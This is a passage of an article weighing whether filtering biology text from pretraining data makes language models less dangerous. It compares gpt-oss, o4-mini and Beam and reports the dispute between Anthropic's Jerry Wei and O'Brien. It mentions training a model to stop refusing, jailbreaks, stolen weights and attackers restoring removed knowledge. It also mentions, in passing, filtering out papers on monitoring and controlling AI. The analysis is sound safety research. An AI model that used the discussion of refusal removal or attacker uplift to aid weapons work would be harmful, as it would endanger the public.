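The closest thing to an unfiltered version of gpt-oss was o4-mini, another OpenAI model that performed about as well on general tests. OpenAI had not halved the biology data for o4-mini, so Wallace and colleagues expected it to do better on biology. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing, as they had done with gpt-oss, and found no such advantage. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

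That conclusion is broader than the comparison supports. The stated difference between the models' data is the halving of biology text, and Wallace and colleagues do not say whether o4-mini's data also went through the weapons filters. If it did, the comparison does not test those filters. The models may also differ in size, architecture and training, any of which could hide an effect.

Halving the biology data would probably have had little effect anyway, just as Roland and colleagues barely set back their model by removing about half of the text on several subjects. The gpt-oss result is therefore compatible with the much larger effects that O'Brien and colleagues found after trying to remove nearly all the text on risky biology.

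Wallace and colleagues also suggest, more reassuringly, that attackers may gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology. This could well be true, but if the model never lost much biology knowledge, an attacker would have little to restore.

More recent tests suggest that gpt-oss still knows a lot about dangerous pathogens. Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models, including the larger gpt-oss, on 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens that could serve as weapons. The models scored between 48% and 61%, with Beam first. The median expert scored below 31% on questions chosen to match their expertise, so gpt-oss did much better than that even after OpenAI's filtering. The comparison can't show how much higher an unfiltered version would have scored, because the models differ in many other ways.

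Both companies partly justified their releases by comparing their models with others that anyone could already download. OpenAI found that on most biology tests, some other open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning the model did not materially add to the risk from comparable open models. This is a reasonable way to assess one release, but it weakens the incentive to filter. If equally capable unfiltered models are available, a developer can meet this standard without removing any hazardous knowledge.

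### Anthropic's doubts and O'Brien's reply

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, has explained on X why the company decided that filtering was not the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. He recognised that its main advantage is making jailbreaks and stolen weights matter much less, because the model knows little about the dangerous subject. But when Anthropic removed only text directly related to such weapons, the effect on the model's abilities was relatively small, and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought that further progress would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that models would become much less useful to scientists.

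Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. He wrote that Anthropic had tried to filter "this kind of data" too, but that it "wasn't enough assurance against misuse". He seems to have been referring to material that models find or use during research, not judging pretraining filters in general. Anthropic preferred classifiers that check prompts and answers, which it can update quickly when someone finds a new jailbreak. Wei left open whether filtering might work better against other risks, for example by removing papers on how developers monitor and control AI systems.

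O'Brien welcomed the account but thought it lacked the details needed to change anyone's mind about filtering. He asked how much ordinary biology knowledge the models had lost for each reduction in dangerous knowledge, and whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages. He also asked whether the company had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In his own group's work, adding more general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. Finally, he asked whether the tests resembled textbook exams or practical tasks, and whether Anthropic had run all these experiments or partly extrapolated from simpler ones.

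Wei's description may be consistent with Anthropic's published experiment, because someone deciding whether a model is safe to release could fairly call the experiment's 2.9-point drop in accuracy small. Wei gave no figures and did not say whether he was referring to that experiment.

The two also had different kinds of developer in mind. Anthropic keeps its weights private and can check every request, so a filter has to add enough to its other safeguards to justify the loss of useful science. O'Brien was mainly concerned with open-weight models, where even an imperfect filter may be worth more because few other safeguards survive release.

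O'Brien also disputed that a company has to choose between safety and usefulness to scientists. It could pretrain one filtered model and make two versions of it. Most people would use the filtered version, while registered biologists would get one pretrained further on the removed text. This would avoid a second full pretraining run. Filtered models can easily learn the missing subject, which would become an advantage. The company would still have to protect the second version's weights.
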